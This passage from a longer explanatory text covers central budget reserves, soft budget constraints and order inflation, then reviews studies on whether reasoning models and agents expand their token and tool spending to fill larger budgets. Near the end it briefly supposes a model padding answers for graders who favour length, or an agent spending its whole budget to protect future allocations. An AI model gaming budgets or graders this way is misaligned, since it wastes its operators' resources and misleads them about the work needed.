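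Letting units carry money forward removes the rush to spend it but lets surpluses build up. In the organization with sixteen units, each needs a margin of 16.45 a quarter for a 95% service level. If the centre grants every unit a new margin each quarter and lets it keep what is left, the units' combined savings grow by about 263 a quarter on average. If the centre instead restores each margin to 16.45, replacing what the unit used or collecting what it saved, the units start every quarter with a combined 263, but they have a reason to spend their savings before losing them. Letting units keep a fixed share, or save up to a cap, is a reasonable compromise.

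### Rules for releasing a reserve

Four rules are common, and each has a price in time or effort.

| Rule | What it prevents | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Written release criteria | Spending the reserve on extras or on whoever asks first | Little for expected problems, more for unusual ones |
| Different people request and approve | Managers using the reserve to hide their own mistakes | The wait for a decision |
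| Return of unused funds | Idle money in one unit while another runs short | A new request if the need comes back |
| Reports of the remaining balance | Discovering too late that the reserve is almost empty | None for the withdrawal itself, but regular paperwork |

Written criteria work best for listed risks. The billing team could agree in advance that if the security test fails, the project manager may spend up to $100,000 on repairs and a second test. Nobody can write such a rule for the new tax law, so someone has to use judgment. Detailed preparation is also slow, and staff on some NASA projects told the auditors that their confidence analysis took several months.

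Waiting for separate approval can cost more than the amount requested. If a team that costs $10,000 a day can do nothing else while it waits ten working days for a decision on $50,000, the wait costs $100,000. It therefore makes sense to let the project manager approve small withdrawals and send only large ones to the sponsor.

Approval provides little protection when the approver doesn't understand the request. The NASA officials who set a project's budget rely on a board of independent experts to test the confidence analysis. One board's technical members spent a couple of hours on the analysis, while another's spent several days. In a later audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General found that the boards lacked agency-level oversight.

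Returning unused funds can matter as much as the size of the central reserve. The 89% figure for ten independent spacecraft depends on each project returning what it doesn't spend, so a project that costs $450 million gives back $50 million of its $500 million. If every project keeps or spends its full $500 million, the central $800 million has only about a two in three chance of covering the overruns. Funds can also be returned before a project ends. Once the billing system passes its security test, for example, the company can release the money it was holding in case the test failed.

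Reports are most useful when they trigger a decision. NASA's *Policy Documents, Decision Memos, and Corrective Action Plans* lists a rule that projects costing between $75 million and $250 million must immediately tell senior leaders and Congress if their estimated development cost rises by 10%. For major projects, according to GAO, NASA must notify Congress when development costs are likely to grow by 15%, and if they grow by more than 30%, work can continue beyond a set period only if Congress reauthorizes the project.

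The reserve balance should appear next to the remaining work and risks, since $40,000 may be plenty in the last week of a project and far too little halfway through. A report that shows only whether a project is within its baseline can miss a reserve that is too small for what remains. SLS Block 1B, an upgraded version of NASA's lunar rocket, was still within its baseline schedule before NASA stopped work on it in 2026, but had only one month of schedule reserve left.

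## How a central reserve can invite overspending

Release rules work only if units believe that the centre will keep to them. If the sponsor of the billing project has always found more money when a project ran out, the project manager knows that the real limit is higher than the written one. This is a soft budget constraint, a spending limit that a unit expects the centre to raise if the unit overspends. A central reserve can make the limit softer because it is money kept ready for units that ask for more.

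### Firms that could not fail

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" to explain how state-owned firms behaved under socialism. The state never closed firms that made losses. Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021) quotes the economist Gérard Roland, who says these firms demanded more and more supplies and hardly responded to prices, which caused general shortages. When the price of steel doubles, a private factory has to buy less, charge more or lose money, but a factory whose losses the state will cover can keep buying as before.

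In *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003), Kornai, Eric Maskin and Roland extended the idea well beyond socialism. They describe a relationship between an organization that is supposed to live within its means and another that may cover its deficit. A rescue makes the first organization's budget soft only if that organization expects the rescue and behaves differently as a result. A town that receives unexpected flood relief still has a hard budget, but its budget becomes soft if it leaves its flood walls unrepaired because relief always comes.

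Expecting a rescue can reverse the usual bias in estimates. A unit that can't get help later has a reason to ask for too much at the start, but one that expects to be rescued can ask for too little to get its project approved. A company that sets up a central reserve to stop padding may therefore start to receive estimates that are too low.

Rescues often have political causes, such as a government's fear of unemployment. Maskin (1996) mentions the socialist commitment to full employment as one possible reason soft budgets were so common in Eastern Europe. He adds that Western economies are less prone to them but not immune. However, a centre that cares only about money can also end up rescuing overspenders.

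### A rescue that pays

*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) shows how this happens, using a model in which a lender can't tell at first whether a project will be quick or slow. The following numbers, in millions of dollars, illustrate the model.

A quick project costs 1 and returns 1.4. A slow project also costs 1, but returns nothing until someone invests another 1, and then returns 1.5, for an overall loss of 0.5. The people running the slow project know this from the start, but they get something from it that the lender can't collect, such as experience or a better reputation. Suppose they gain 0.2 from finishing the project and lose 0.1 if they have to stop halfway.

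| What happens to the slow project | Result for the centre | Result for the unit |
|---|---|---|
| It never starts | 0 | 0 |
| It stops when the first payment runs out | −1 | −0.1 |
| The centre makes the second payment | −0.5 | +0.2 |

The centre would like to promise that it will never make a second payment. If the unit believed that promise, it would not propose the project. But once the centre has made the first payment, paying another 1 brings in 1.5, so it is better off paying. The unit can work this out in advance, so it proposes the project anyway.

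How much this costs the centre depends on the mix of proposals. If 80% of them are quick projects, the centre earns an average of 0.22 per proposal, compared with 0.32 if the slow projects had stayed away. If fewer than about 56% are quick, the centre loses money on average and is better off funding nobody, so the quick projects lose their funding too.

A centre that cares about its units finds it even harder to refuse. If the second payment brought in only 0.9, a centre that counted only money would stop the project, but one that also counted the unit's benefit of 0.2 would see a total of 1.1 and pay.

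### What a second lender changes

Dewatripont and Maskin found that the refusal can become credible if the first lender has no money left and the unit must find a second lender. This is because the second lender can't observe the first lender's supervision, which affects how well the project turns out.

Suppose a finished slow project earns either 3.2 or nothing. Its chance of success is 75% if the first lender supervises it closely, at a cost of 0.9, and 30% otherwise. A single lender that keeps all the proceeds will supervise closely, because doing so raises the expected return by 1.44, more than the 0.9 it costs. The project then brings in 2.4 on average, or 1.5 after the cost of supervision, as in the table.

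A second lender who trusted the first to supervise would want 1.33 from a successful project, to get back 1 on average. That would leave 1.87 for the first lender. Close supervision would raise the first lender's expected income by only 0.84, which is less than it costs, so the first lender would not supervise closely. Without supervision, the project earns 0.96 on average, so nobody will lend 1 for it. The unit foresees that it will have to stop halfway and does not propose the project.

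A second lender also helps for a simpler reason: a rescue is harder to arrange when more people have to agree to it. Dewatripont and Maskin take this point from research on finance.

In their model, the important difference between lenders is how much money each still has free to lend. They describe the centre of a socialist economy as "too liquid" because it can print more. A central reserve is also money deliberately kept free. In the sixteen-unit organization, a unit that has used up its margin of 16.45 would have to persuade another unit to give up part of its margin. If the centre instead holds a pool of 66, the unit only has to persuade the centre.

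### Paying a sixteenth of the bill

Units can also overspend when the centre never revises its decisions, because of what economists call a common-pool problem. If sixteen units share the cost of a reserve equally, a unit that draws a dollar pays about six cents of it and the others pay the rest.

Suppose the first dollar that a unit draws is worth $2 to it, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching $1 after $10,000 and nothing after $20,000. The organization as a whole gains most if each unit stops at $10,000. But if n units share the cost, each will keep drawing until another dollar is worth only 1/n of a dollar to it. With x as the amount drawn in thousands of dollars,

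2 − x/10 = 1/n, so x = 20 − 10/n.

| Units sharing the cost | Each unit draws | Net gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | $15,000 | $3,750 |
| 4 | $17,500 | $2,190 |
| 16 | $19,400 | $600 |

With sixteen units, most of the benefit of the reserve is gone, although each unit is doing what is best for itself. All would gain from an agreement to stop at $10,000, but each would also gain by breaking it. The example assumes that the centre grants every request and that units ignore the costs they impose on each other. In a small organization where everyone can see how much each unit draws, the loss would probably be smaller.

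A believable promise not to rescue anyone would solve the problem of the slow project, but units could still draw too much of the money the rules allow. Even a strict limit on the total may only make units rush to draw money first, since a unit that waits may find the reserve empty.

### Asking for more than you need

A centre can avoid the race by collecting all the requests before dividing its reserve in proportion to them, but this gives units a reason to exaggerate. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) calls the result the rationing game. In the paper's model, several shops order from a manufacturer without knowing how much it will be able to produce.

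In a simple version, two shops each need 60 units. There is a 50% chance that the supplier has enough to fill every order, and a 50% chance that it has only 100 units, which it divides in proportion to the orders. Each missing unit costs a shop $4, and each leftover unit costs it $1.

| Orders | Deliveries if stock is scarce | Leftovers if stock is plentiful | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 50 and 50 | None | $20 each |
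| 90 and 60 | 60 and 40 | 30 and 0 | $15 and $40 |
| 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 | 40 and 40 | $40 each |

If both shops order what they need, either can save $5 by ordering 90 instead, at the other's expense. The other then has a reason to order more too. When both order the same amount z, adding one unit to a shop's order brings it an extra 25/z units if stock is scarce. With a 50% chance of scarcity and a cost of $4 per missing unit, this saves the shop an average of 50/z dollars. The added unit also has a 50% chance of becoming a leftover, which costs 50 cents on average. The saving equals this cost when z is 100, so neither shop gains by changing its order when both order 100. They then get no more stock than if both had ordered what they needed, and their expected costs are twice as high.

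The risk of receiving everything they order keeps shops from raising their orders further. Lariviere and Cachon point out in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation* that each shop therefore has to guess both what the others want and how much they will exaggerate.

The supplier now sees orders for 200 units when the shops need 120, and may expand to meet demand that doesn't exist. Lee and colleagues warn that such orders can have "little or even negative informational value". Shops exaggerate only when they expect a shortage, so their orders swing more than their sales. If a wholesaler stands between the shops and the manufacturer, it may exaggerate as well, and the swings grow at each step, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

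A central reserve can cause information to be lost in the same way. If the centre treats requests as a record of what units need, inflated requests in one year will seem to justify a larger reserve in the next.

### Evidence from towns and laboratories

The effect of expected rescues has been measured best in Swedish local government. *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint* (Pettersson-Lidbom, 2010) studies the years 1979 to 1992, when the central government made 1,408 discretionary payments to municipalities. Sweden had fewer than 300 municipalities, so the average one received a payment about every three years and had good reason to expect another.

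Towns' expectations of help are hard to observe. Comparing towns that received payments with towns that did not would be misleading, because a town in financial trouble is likely to have more debt and also receive more help. An earlier version of the study therefore predicted each town's expectations from the help that it and other municipalities had received in the past. Pettersson-Lidbom concludes that moving from a hard to a soft budget constraint raised a municipality's debt by more than 20% on average.

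That is a large effect, and the design is much better than a simple comparison. It still depends on the assumption that past payments influenced debt only through expectations. This is doubtful for a town's own past payments, since the troubles that led to them may have lasted and raised its debt directly. It is less doubtful for payments to other towns. Higher debt is also not the same as waste, because some of the borrowing may have paid for useful roads or schools.

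Order inflation is easier to test, because researchers can give people a known need and see how much they order. In *Ordering Behavior and the Impact of Allocation Mechanisms*, Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz (2022) had people order for shops that shared a central distribution centre, and compared three ways of dividing the stock. The proportional rule works as in the example above. A linear rule cuts every order by the same number of units. A uniform rule offers every shop an equal share, and if one shop orders less, the others divide what it leaves.

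In an example from the Zaragoza Logistics Center, two shops order 80 and 40 units when only 100 are available. The proportional rule gives them 67 and 33, the linear rule 70 and 30, and the uniform rule 60 and 40. Under the uniform rule, the larger shop would still get 60 even if it ordered 200.

The participants changed their orders most under the linear rule and least under the uniform one, as the theory predicts. Under all three rules, these changes lowered the shops' profits and sent stock to the wrong places. So people responded to the incentive to exaggerate, but some also misstated their needs under the uniform rule, where they had nothing to gain.

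### Making the limit believable

The simplest remedy is to give the centre less to spend. A centre with an empty reserve cannot rescue anyone if it can't borrow and nobody above it will refill the reserve. These conditions often don't hold, because the executives who set the limit can usually change it. A small reserve also encourages people to ask for money early in the year, before it runs out.

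Dividing the money among several financiers makes refusal more credible, but it can also prevent good projects that take a long time. Suppose competent units choose between the quick project, which earns 0.4, and an ambitious one that costs 1 in each of two stages and returns 3, for a profit of 1. After the first stage, nobody can distinguish the ambitious project from a slow one. If units expect nobody to pay for the second stage, they choose the quick project.

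When competent units make 80% of the proposals, the hard budget earns an average of 0.32 per proposal. A centre that always pays for the second stage earns 0.70, even though it also pays for the slow projects. The soft budget is better here whenever competent units make more than about 45% of the proposals. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest this may help explain why German and Japanese firms, which relied more on large banks, seemed to plan further ahead than British and American ones. They call their model highly stylized, and the countries differed in many other ways.

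Fixed shares remove the reason to exaggerate, but they can also remove the benefit of pooling. If the centre divides its 66 equally among the sixteen units and never moves any of it, each can count on only about 4.1, which is enough in 66% of quarters instead of 95%. The uniform rule is better because it gives other units what one unit doesn't want, but it still ignores differences in need, so shops that need 80 and 60 items would get 50 each. Cho and Tang (2014) discuss a result showing that the uniform rule can also fail when shops compete for the same customers, presumably because a shop then gains by keeping stock from its rival.

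Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, proved that no rule that makes shops order honestly also maximizes their total profit. Honest ordering can leave everyone, including the shops, worse off, because a supplier facing inflated orders may build more capacity, and the extra capacity can be worth more than accurate orders. An organization whose reserve is already too large has less to gain from extra capacity.

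Another option is to base shares on past sales, as General Motors did with scarce cars. A dealer can then raise its share by selling more, but not by ordering more. In *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, Cachon and Lariviere analyse how this lets retailers influence their later shares. A dealer might cut prices in a quiet month to protect its share for a busy one. A centre that based shares on past withdrawals would create a worse incentive, because units would keep their claim by withdrawing money they didn't need.

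In the example with two shops, expected costs fall from $40 to $20 if the supplier adds a $1 charge to the cost of every leftover. An extra unit on a shop's order then costs it $1 on average. When both shops order 60, that unit is worth only 83 cents, so neither wants to ask for more, and nobody ever has to pay the charge. If returns are free and leftovers cost nothing, the shops have no reason to stop raising their orders.

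Some buyers accept limits on how much they can revise their forecasts. Lee and colleagues describe a common contract in which a buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer can change it by up to 30% four weeks later, and by up to 15% four weeks after that. The order is then binding. A shop that forecasts 60 units can still order almost 90, but only if it starts raising its forecast well before it knows whether stock will be scarce.

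A centre can also refuse a rescue to build a reputation for strictness. In the example of the slow project, refusing the second payment costs the centre 0.5, and each slow project that stays away later saves it 0.5. One refusal therefore recovers its cost if it deters one later proposal. A centre that deals with many units year after year has more reason to be strict than a lender with a single client. But if one unit is ten times the size of the rest, refusing to rescue it costs 5, and everyone can see why the centre might make an exception.

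Units also learn from what happens to others. *Assist or Desist?*, a study of conditional bailouts in Sweden, examines 23 municipalities that applied for help and did not get it, because a rejection is a sign that bailouts are harder to get than a town had thought.

### The cost of always refusing

A centre that never rescues any unit avoids the soft budget constraint but provides no insurance. The sixteen units pooled their reserves because some of them would run short through bad luck. If they can't rely on the pool, they will want their own margins back, and the total they hold could rise from 66 back to 263.

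Suppose a sound project costs 1 and returns 1.5, but has a 20% chance of an accident that costs another 1 to fix. The project earns 0.3 on average if the centre pays for accidents and 0.2 if the centre abandons the project after one. Paying adds 0.1 per sound project because each rescue spends 1 to save a return of 1.5. But a policy of paying also attracts slow projects, which lose 0.5 each. The centre should therefore pay if there are more than five sound projects for every slow one, and refuse if there are fewer.

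The centre may be able to do better by charging for rescues. Suppose it charges a unit 0.25 for any rescue, and all units still value a finished project at 0.2 and lose 0.1 if they have to stop. A slow project now leaves its unit worse off whether or not the unit accepts a rescue, so the unit doesn't propose it. A sound unit that has an accident loses 0.05 if it pays the charge and 0.1 if it stops, so it accepts the rescue. The table shows the total profit from the projects, excluding the charges.

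| Sixteen units | Rescue everyone free | Refuse everyone | Charge 0.25 for a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 sound, 2 slow | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 13 sound, 3 slow | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The centre can impose the charge without knowing which units are sound, but the charge has to be between 0.2 and 0.3. A lower charge would not deter slow projects, and with a higher one, even an unlucky unit with a sound project would rather give up. The charge also has to affect the people running the project personally. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model they have no money of their own, and the lender cannot take away their experience or reputation. A company could reduce a unit's next budget instead, though this will not deter a manager who expects to have moved on by then, or one who expects the centre to make up the difference.

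## Do reasoning models use all the tokens they are allowed?

People sometimes use up a margin by stretching the work to fill it, and an AI unit could do the same with tokens. Many AI units run on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. Given a simple arithmetic problem, such a model may write a few hundred tokens of working, check the result and then give a number. Providers usually charge for the working as well as the answer, and every token takes time to generate. A token budget, the amount of text a model may or should generate while working on a problem, therefore limits both cost and delay.

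A model stops reasoning when it generates an end marker, which can happen long before the token budget runs out. If Parkinson's law applied, a larger budget would lead the model to reason longer even on problems that didn't need it.

### Four ways to control the length

| Control | What happens | What it can reveal about Parkinson's law |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Software cuts the text off at a fixed number of tokens, usually without telling the model | Whether a lower cap was cutting answers short |
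| Requested length | The prompt asks for a certain number of tokens, but nothing enforces it | Whether a larger stated allowance leads to more working |
| Effort setting | The user picks a level such as "low" or "high", and the model tends to write less or more | Little, because the level is an instruction to work harder |
| Forced continuation | Software removes the closing marker and inserts a word such as "Wait" | Nothing, because the model had already tried to stop |

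A hard cap limits how many tokens a model can generate, while a requested length asks it to aim for a certain number. Forced continuation keeps the model from stopping early, so if it then generates more tokens, this doesn't show that it would have done so when free to stop.

### Raising the cap

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, varied the hard cap on tokens for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,319 school mathematics problems. With a cap of 256 tokens, the software cut off 59% of the answers and the model got 52% of the problems right. With 512 tokens, it cut off 3% and accuracy rose to 92%. With 1,024 tokens, it cut off 0.2% and accuracy was 93%. In a separate run with reasoning switched on and a cap of 256, the model used every token on its working and never reached the answer field, and accuracy was 8%.

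A token cap can affect accuracy even when it is far above average use. Skywork AI's *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about images. On one test, the model used an average of 1,272 tokens, about 8% of its 16,384-token cap, yet lower caps reduced its accuracy.

| Hard cap | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 tokens | 61.6% |
| About 2,000 | 67.7% |
| About 4,000 | 72.3% |
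| About 8,000 | 75.2% |
| About 16,000 | 76.0% |

The model scored 68.9% with no reasoning, so a cap of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens was worse than telling it to answer immediately. The likely reason is that the number of tokens needed has a long right tail, as in the billing job. Most questions need little reasoning and a few need a lot. The large cap is a safety margin for those few, and it uses no extra tokens on the others because the model stops early.

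*TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) found the same pattern in a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to find quotations in long transcripts of speeches in the US Congress. Given a large reasoning allowance, the model used only about 600 to 850 tokens. This reasoning raised accuracy from about 37% to more than 70% with the most awkward transcript layout.

### Requested lengths and effort settings

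Parkinson's law is about people who know how much time they have, so a token limit requested in the prompt tests it better than a cap hidden from the model. Verma asked two models to keep their reasoning under a stated number of tokens while solving school mathematics problems.

| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B used | Accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
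| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

Both models used more tokens than the tightest request specified and far fewer than the loosest. When the request rose from 512 to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-8B used 68 of the 512 extra tokens (13%) and Qwen3-30B-A3B used 86 (17%), with no clear change in accuracy. The cause of the increase is uncertain, since a request for 1,024 tokens may also suggest that the user wants a more careful solution.

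The request was a poor way to save money, because a user who asked for 256 tokens paid for 433. Verma therefore recommends a hard cap for anyone who needs a firm limit, although a cap that is too tight can cut off the answer.

Effort settings are harder to judge because a level such as "low" doesn't specify a number of tokens to compare with actual use. Verma left out gpt-oss-20b, a model with such a setting, because the test software could not count its reasoning tokens. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of how well agents predict their own budgets, ran Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort and GPT-5.2 with no reasoning effort. Because each model ran at only one level, the results can't show how many tokens a higher level would add.

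Even if the "high" effort setting doubled a model's token use, this would not be an example of Parkinson's law, because the user asked for more work. A fair test would keep the effort setting fixed, tell the model it has a larger budget and check whether it uses more tokens. Researchers who study single answers mostly use small open models, because they can read the reasoning, count its tokens and cut it short. The newest commercial models may stop reasoning at different points.

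### Forcing a model to continue

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested three small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Whenever a model was about to stop reasoning, the software blocked the end marker and added "Wait". In one experiment, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning length grew from 385 to about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% as the average increased to 15,980.

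They attribute the decline to the growing variety of the model's answers. A little more reasoning lets the model move away from a wrong first idea, but each further "Wait" makes its answers more varied, and eventually it also moves away from right ones. When they divided the same number of tokens among several independent attempts and took the most common answer, accuracy was up to about 20% higher. A model with spare tokens may therefore do better to start again than to continue.

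Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, forced a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, to use between 500 and 16,000 tokens on 60 competition problems. They counted how often its answer changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. They report that harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones beyond about 7,000 tokens.

That threshold is doubtful because it doesn't fit the paper's accuracy figures. Each helpful change adds a correct answer and each harmful one removes one, so accuracy should have fallen beyond 7,000 tokens. Instead it rose from 53.8% at 8,000 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. By these figures, extra reasoning stopped helping at around 12,000 tokens and did little harm after that.

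They also looked at 312 cases in which the model wrote more than 8,000 tokens without being forced to. Accuracy was 52% when it wrote 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47% when it wrote 12,000 to 16,000. But models tend to write more on harder problems, where they are also more often wrong, so the extra length may not have caused the lower accuracy.

### Working that continues after the right answer

Models also write much more reasoning than they need when they aren't forced to. Researchers measure this by cutting off a finished chain of reasoning at many points and asking the model for an answer at each one.

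Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, did this with six open models on mathematics, science and programming problems. On average, 64% of the reasoning came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9 percentage points below the peak. On one set of mathematics problems, 79% of the reasoning came after the peak, but accuracy then fell by less than 2 points. On graduate-level science questions, 61% came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

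*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of stopping a model's reasoning at the first point that gives the correct answer. For Qwen3 on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, this would have raised accuracy from 58% to 92% and cut the average length of the reasoning from 373 steps to 30. In a third of cases, the model had the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one.

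These figures exaggerate what better stopping could achieve, because researchers chose the stopping points after seeing which answers were right. A model that guesses at random among four options, independently at each of ten points, has a 94% chance of choosing the right one at least once. The method would count that guess as a correct answer the model later abandoned. This is less of a problem in the mathematics competition, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

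Practical rules for stopping early do worse. On image questions, Caldarella and colleagues stopped the models once their answer had stayed the same for five steps. This cut the reasoning from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Guan and colleagues found that the share of unneeded reasoning differed by about 20 percentage points between two attempts by the same model at the same question, so a fixed cap that suits one attempt may be wrong for the next.

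All this text is wasted, but it is not evidence that work expands to fill the token limit, because neither study varied the limit to see whether the waste grew with it. A model may check its answer five times whether its limit is 16,000 tokens or 32,000.

### How training affects stopping

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that earn a high reward. Skywork AI gave 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the right format. A well-formatted answer therefore earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0.2 if it was wrong, whether the working took 500 tokens or 5,000.

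Suppose 2,000 extra tokens of checking raise the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 91%. The expected reward rises by 0.008, so training slightly favours the extra checking, however much compute it takes. If the extra tokens don't affect the answer, training neither encourages nor discourages them.

But if the developer subtracts a length penalty of 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens, the extra checking adds a penalty of 0.02 and is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 2.5 percentage points.

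| Effect of 2,000 extra tokens | No penalty | 0.01 per 1,000 tokens | 0.05 per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, chance rises by 1 point | +0.008 | −0.012 | −0.092 |
| Hard problem, chance rises by 10 points | +0.08 | +0.06 | −0.02 |

With the small penalty, the model learns to stop early on easy problems and continue on hard ones, but with the large penalty it learns to give up on both. A length limit during training can also act as a penalty, because an answer cut off at the limit cannot earn the reward for being correct.

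Training can shorten a model's reasoning with little loss of accuracy. Caldarella and colleagues compared a model that its developers had encouraged to think with one that had learned to choose whether to reason at all. The second wrote an average of 11 steps, compared with 23 for the first, and was almost as accurate (66.3% compared with 66.6%). The models may differ in other ways, so training may not explain the whole difference.

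*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why models fail to stop. Signals inside a model often indicate whether its current answer is correct, but the model makes poor use of them and keeps checking. Some models continue even when the prompt tells them to answer directly. Another study in the review found that the length of a model's reasoning often reflects how closely the problem resembles the training data rather than its complexity. This is more like a habit than a response to the token budget, much as Aronson's students kept taking longer over a task after the time limit was removed.

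### Hard problems need more room

Cutting every token budget to prevent overthinking would hurt performance on hard problems. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy on competition problems rose from 37.8% with 2,000 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000. On another set of mathematics problems, rated by difficulty, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

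Reasoning models do not always use the tokens they have, even when a problem calls for them. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which models' reasoning got longer as puzzles became more complex, then got shorter on the most complex ones, although the models had plenty of tokens left. This is the reverse of Parkinson's law, that work expands to fill the time available, and is more like a person giving up on a job because it is too difficult.

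### Agents that can always do one more thing

An agent works through many steps and can use its budget for searches, tests or help from a stronger model. It nearly always has something else to try, so its work is more likely to expand to fill the budget than a model's work on a single answer.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a list of priced actions and a stated budget. A local search cost 18 units and a deep research tool cost 260. On 72 questions, an ordinary search was enough to find the answer. The paper tested each question with budgets of 90, 240 and 480 units.

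| Model | Average spending with 90 | With 240 | With 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

All three models spent more when given larger budgets, though cheap evidence could settle the questions. This is the clearest sign of Parkinson's law in an AI system. Gemini used the deep research tool on 1.4% of the questions with the middle budget and 19.4% with the largest, which accounts for most of the increase in its spending between those two budgets. Each model tried each question only once per budget, but all three spent more at every step up in budget.

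Larger budgets did not make the agents spend where it was needed. Another 115 questions could be answered only with the deep research tool, at a total cost of about 322 units. GPT-5.4 used the tool on none of these questions with a budget of 202 units, on one with 370 and on three with 644.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit from 30 searches to 100 only increased its average use from 13.77 searches to 14.24. The model stopped once it had found a plausible answer, and its accuracy barely changed. Agents that kept track of their remaining budget performed better than this standard agent, which did not.

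*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam et al., 2026) reports less encouraging results on telling agents their limits. An open model tried to repair 136 faulty programs, four times each, under five conditions. A "placebo" condition added an unrelated sentence to the prompt, to separate the effect of the budget from that of any extra text.

| Condition | Programs repaired | Average tokens per run |
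|---|---|---|
| No cap, no mention of a budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Told of a 1,532-token budget that nobody enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Enforced cap, no mention of it | 53.5% | 630 |
| Enforced cap, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Enforced cap, told of it | 57.9% | 609 |

The agent used six times its stated budget when the cap was not enforced. When it was enforced, telling the agent about the cap worked no better than giving it the unrelated sentence. Program repair may leave little to plan, since the cap allowed only about two attempts, whereas a search agent can spread its budget over dozens of small steps.

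Removing the silent cap raised the share of repaired programs by 20 percentage points and added about 9,460 tokens to the average run. Each additional repair therefore took about 47,000 tokens, compared with about 1,200 per repair under the cap.

In the first condition, a quarter of the runs hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. The main cause was probably the program that ran the agent, not a tendency for work to expand to fill the budget. After each attempt, the program reported how many tests had passed and prompted the agent to try again, up to ten times. It gave the agent no way to declare the task hopeless. A weaker model in the same study used up every capped budget without repairing anything.

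An agent that could recognize a hopeless task would save most of this. *BAGEN* asks models to estimate how much budget a task still needs or to reply that it is impossible. It then weighs the tokens saved by stopping runs that would have failed against the loss of runs that would have succeeded.

Some agents run out of budget while they are still making progress. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn a language model's abilities into something cheaper to run. Some runs that had hit the budget limit improved substantially when they were allowed to continue. But the number of runs that performed clearly worse than the original model fell only from 48 to 47 out of 60, so a shortage of tokens was not the main problem for most of these agents.

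### How far the comparison with Parkinson's law holds

The experiments that gave models a stated or larger token allowance can be compared, like those with people, by the share of the extra allowance used.

| Model and task | Increase in allowance | Share of the increase used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, searches | 30 to 100 searches | Under 1% | *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* |
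| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 512 to 1,024 tokens | 13% | Verma |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, school mathematics | 512 to 1,024 tokens | 17% | Verma |
| GPT-5.4, easy research questions | 90 to 480 units | 14% | Wu and colleagues |
| Sonnet, easy research questions | 90 to 480 units | 18% | Wu and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy research questions | 90 to 480 units | 34% | Wu and colleagues |

People showed a similar range, using about 5% to 7% of their extra time on a jigsaw puzzle and about 30% on preparing a talk. The law does not hold literally in either case, because most of the extra allowance goes unused. The evidence for the weaker version, in which a larger known allowance leads to somewhat more work, is fair for agents and slight for single answers.

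The causes are probably different for people and models. People stretch work to avoid sitting idle, to earn more when paid by the hour or to protect themselves from shorter deadlines later. A model that finishes early has no idle time to fill, and a reward like Skywork AI's gives no credit for using up the allowance. Training could still give a model a reason to use more tokens, for example if the people or programs that grade its answers score longer ones higher. An agent might also learn to use its whole budget if its operator cut the next one whenever some was left over.

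The student syndrome has no obvious counterpart in reasoning models, since a model starts generating as soon as it receives the problem. Polishing does have one. A model may check a correct answer again, or buy deep research to confirm what a cheap search has found, much as the project leaders used their surplus hours for extra testing and documentation.

For single questions, a generous hard cap therefore wastes few tokens, while a tight one can ruin the answer. Budgets for agents need more care, because stating a budget can encourage unnecessary purchases, and agents can use up the whole budget on a task they cannot solve. The longest task in these experiments was small compared with a software project that takes an agent several days. An agent on such a project can always add another test or tidy the design, so it could use far more of a large budget than these figures suggest.

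## Total reserves held by AI units under local and central control

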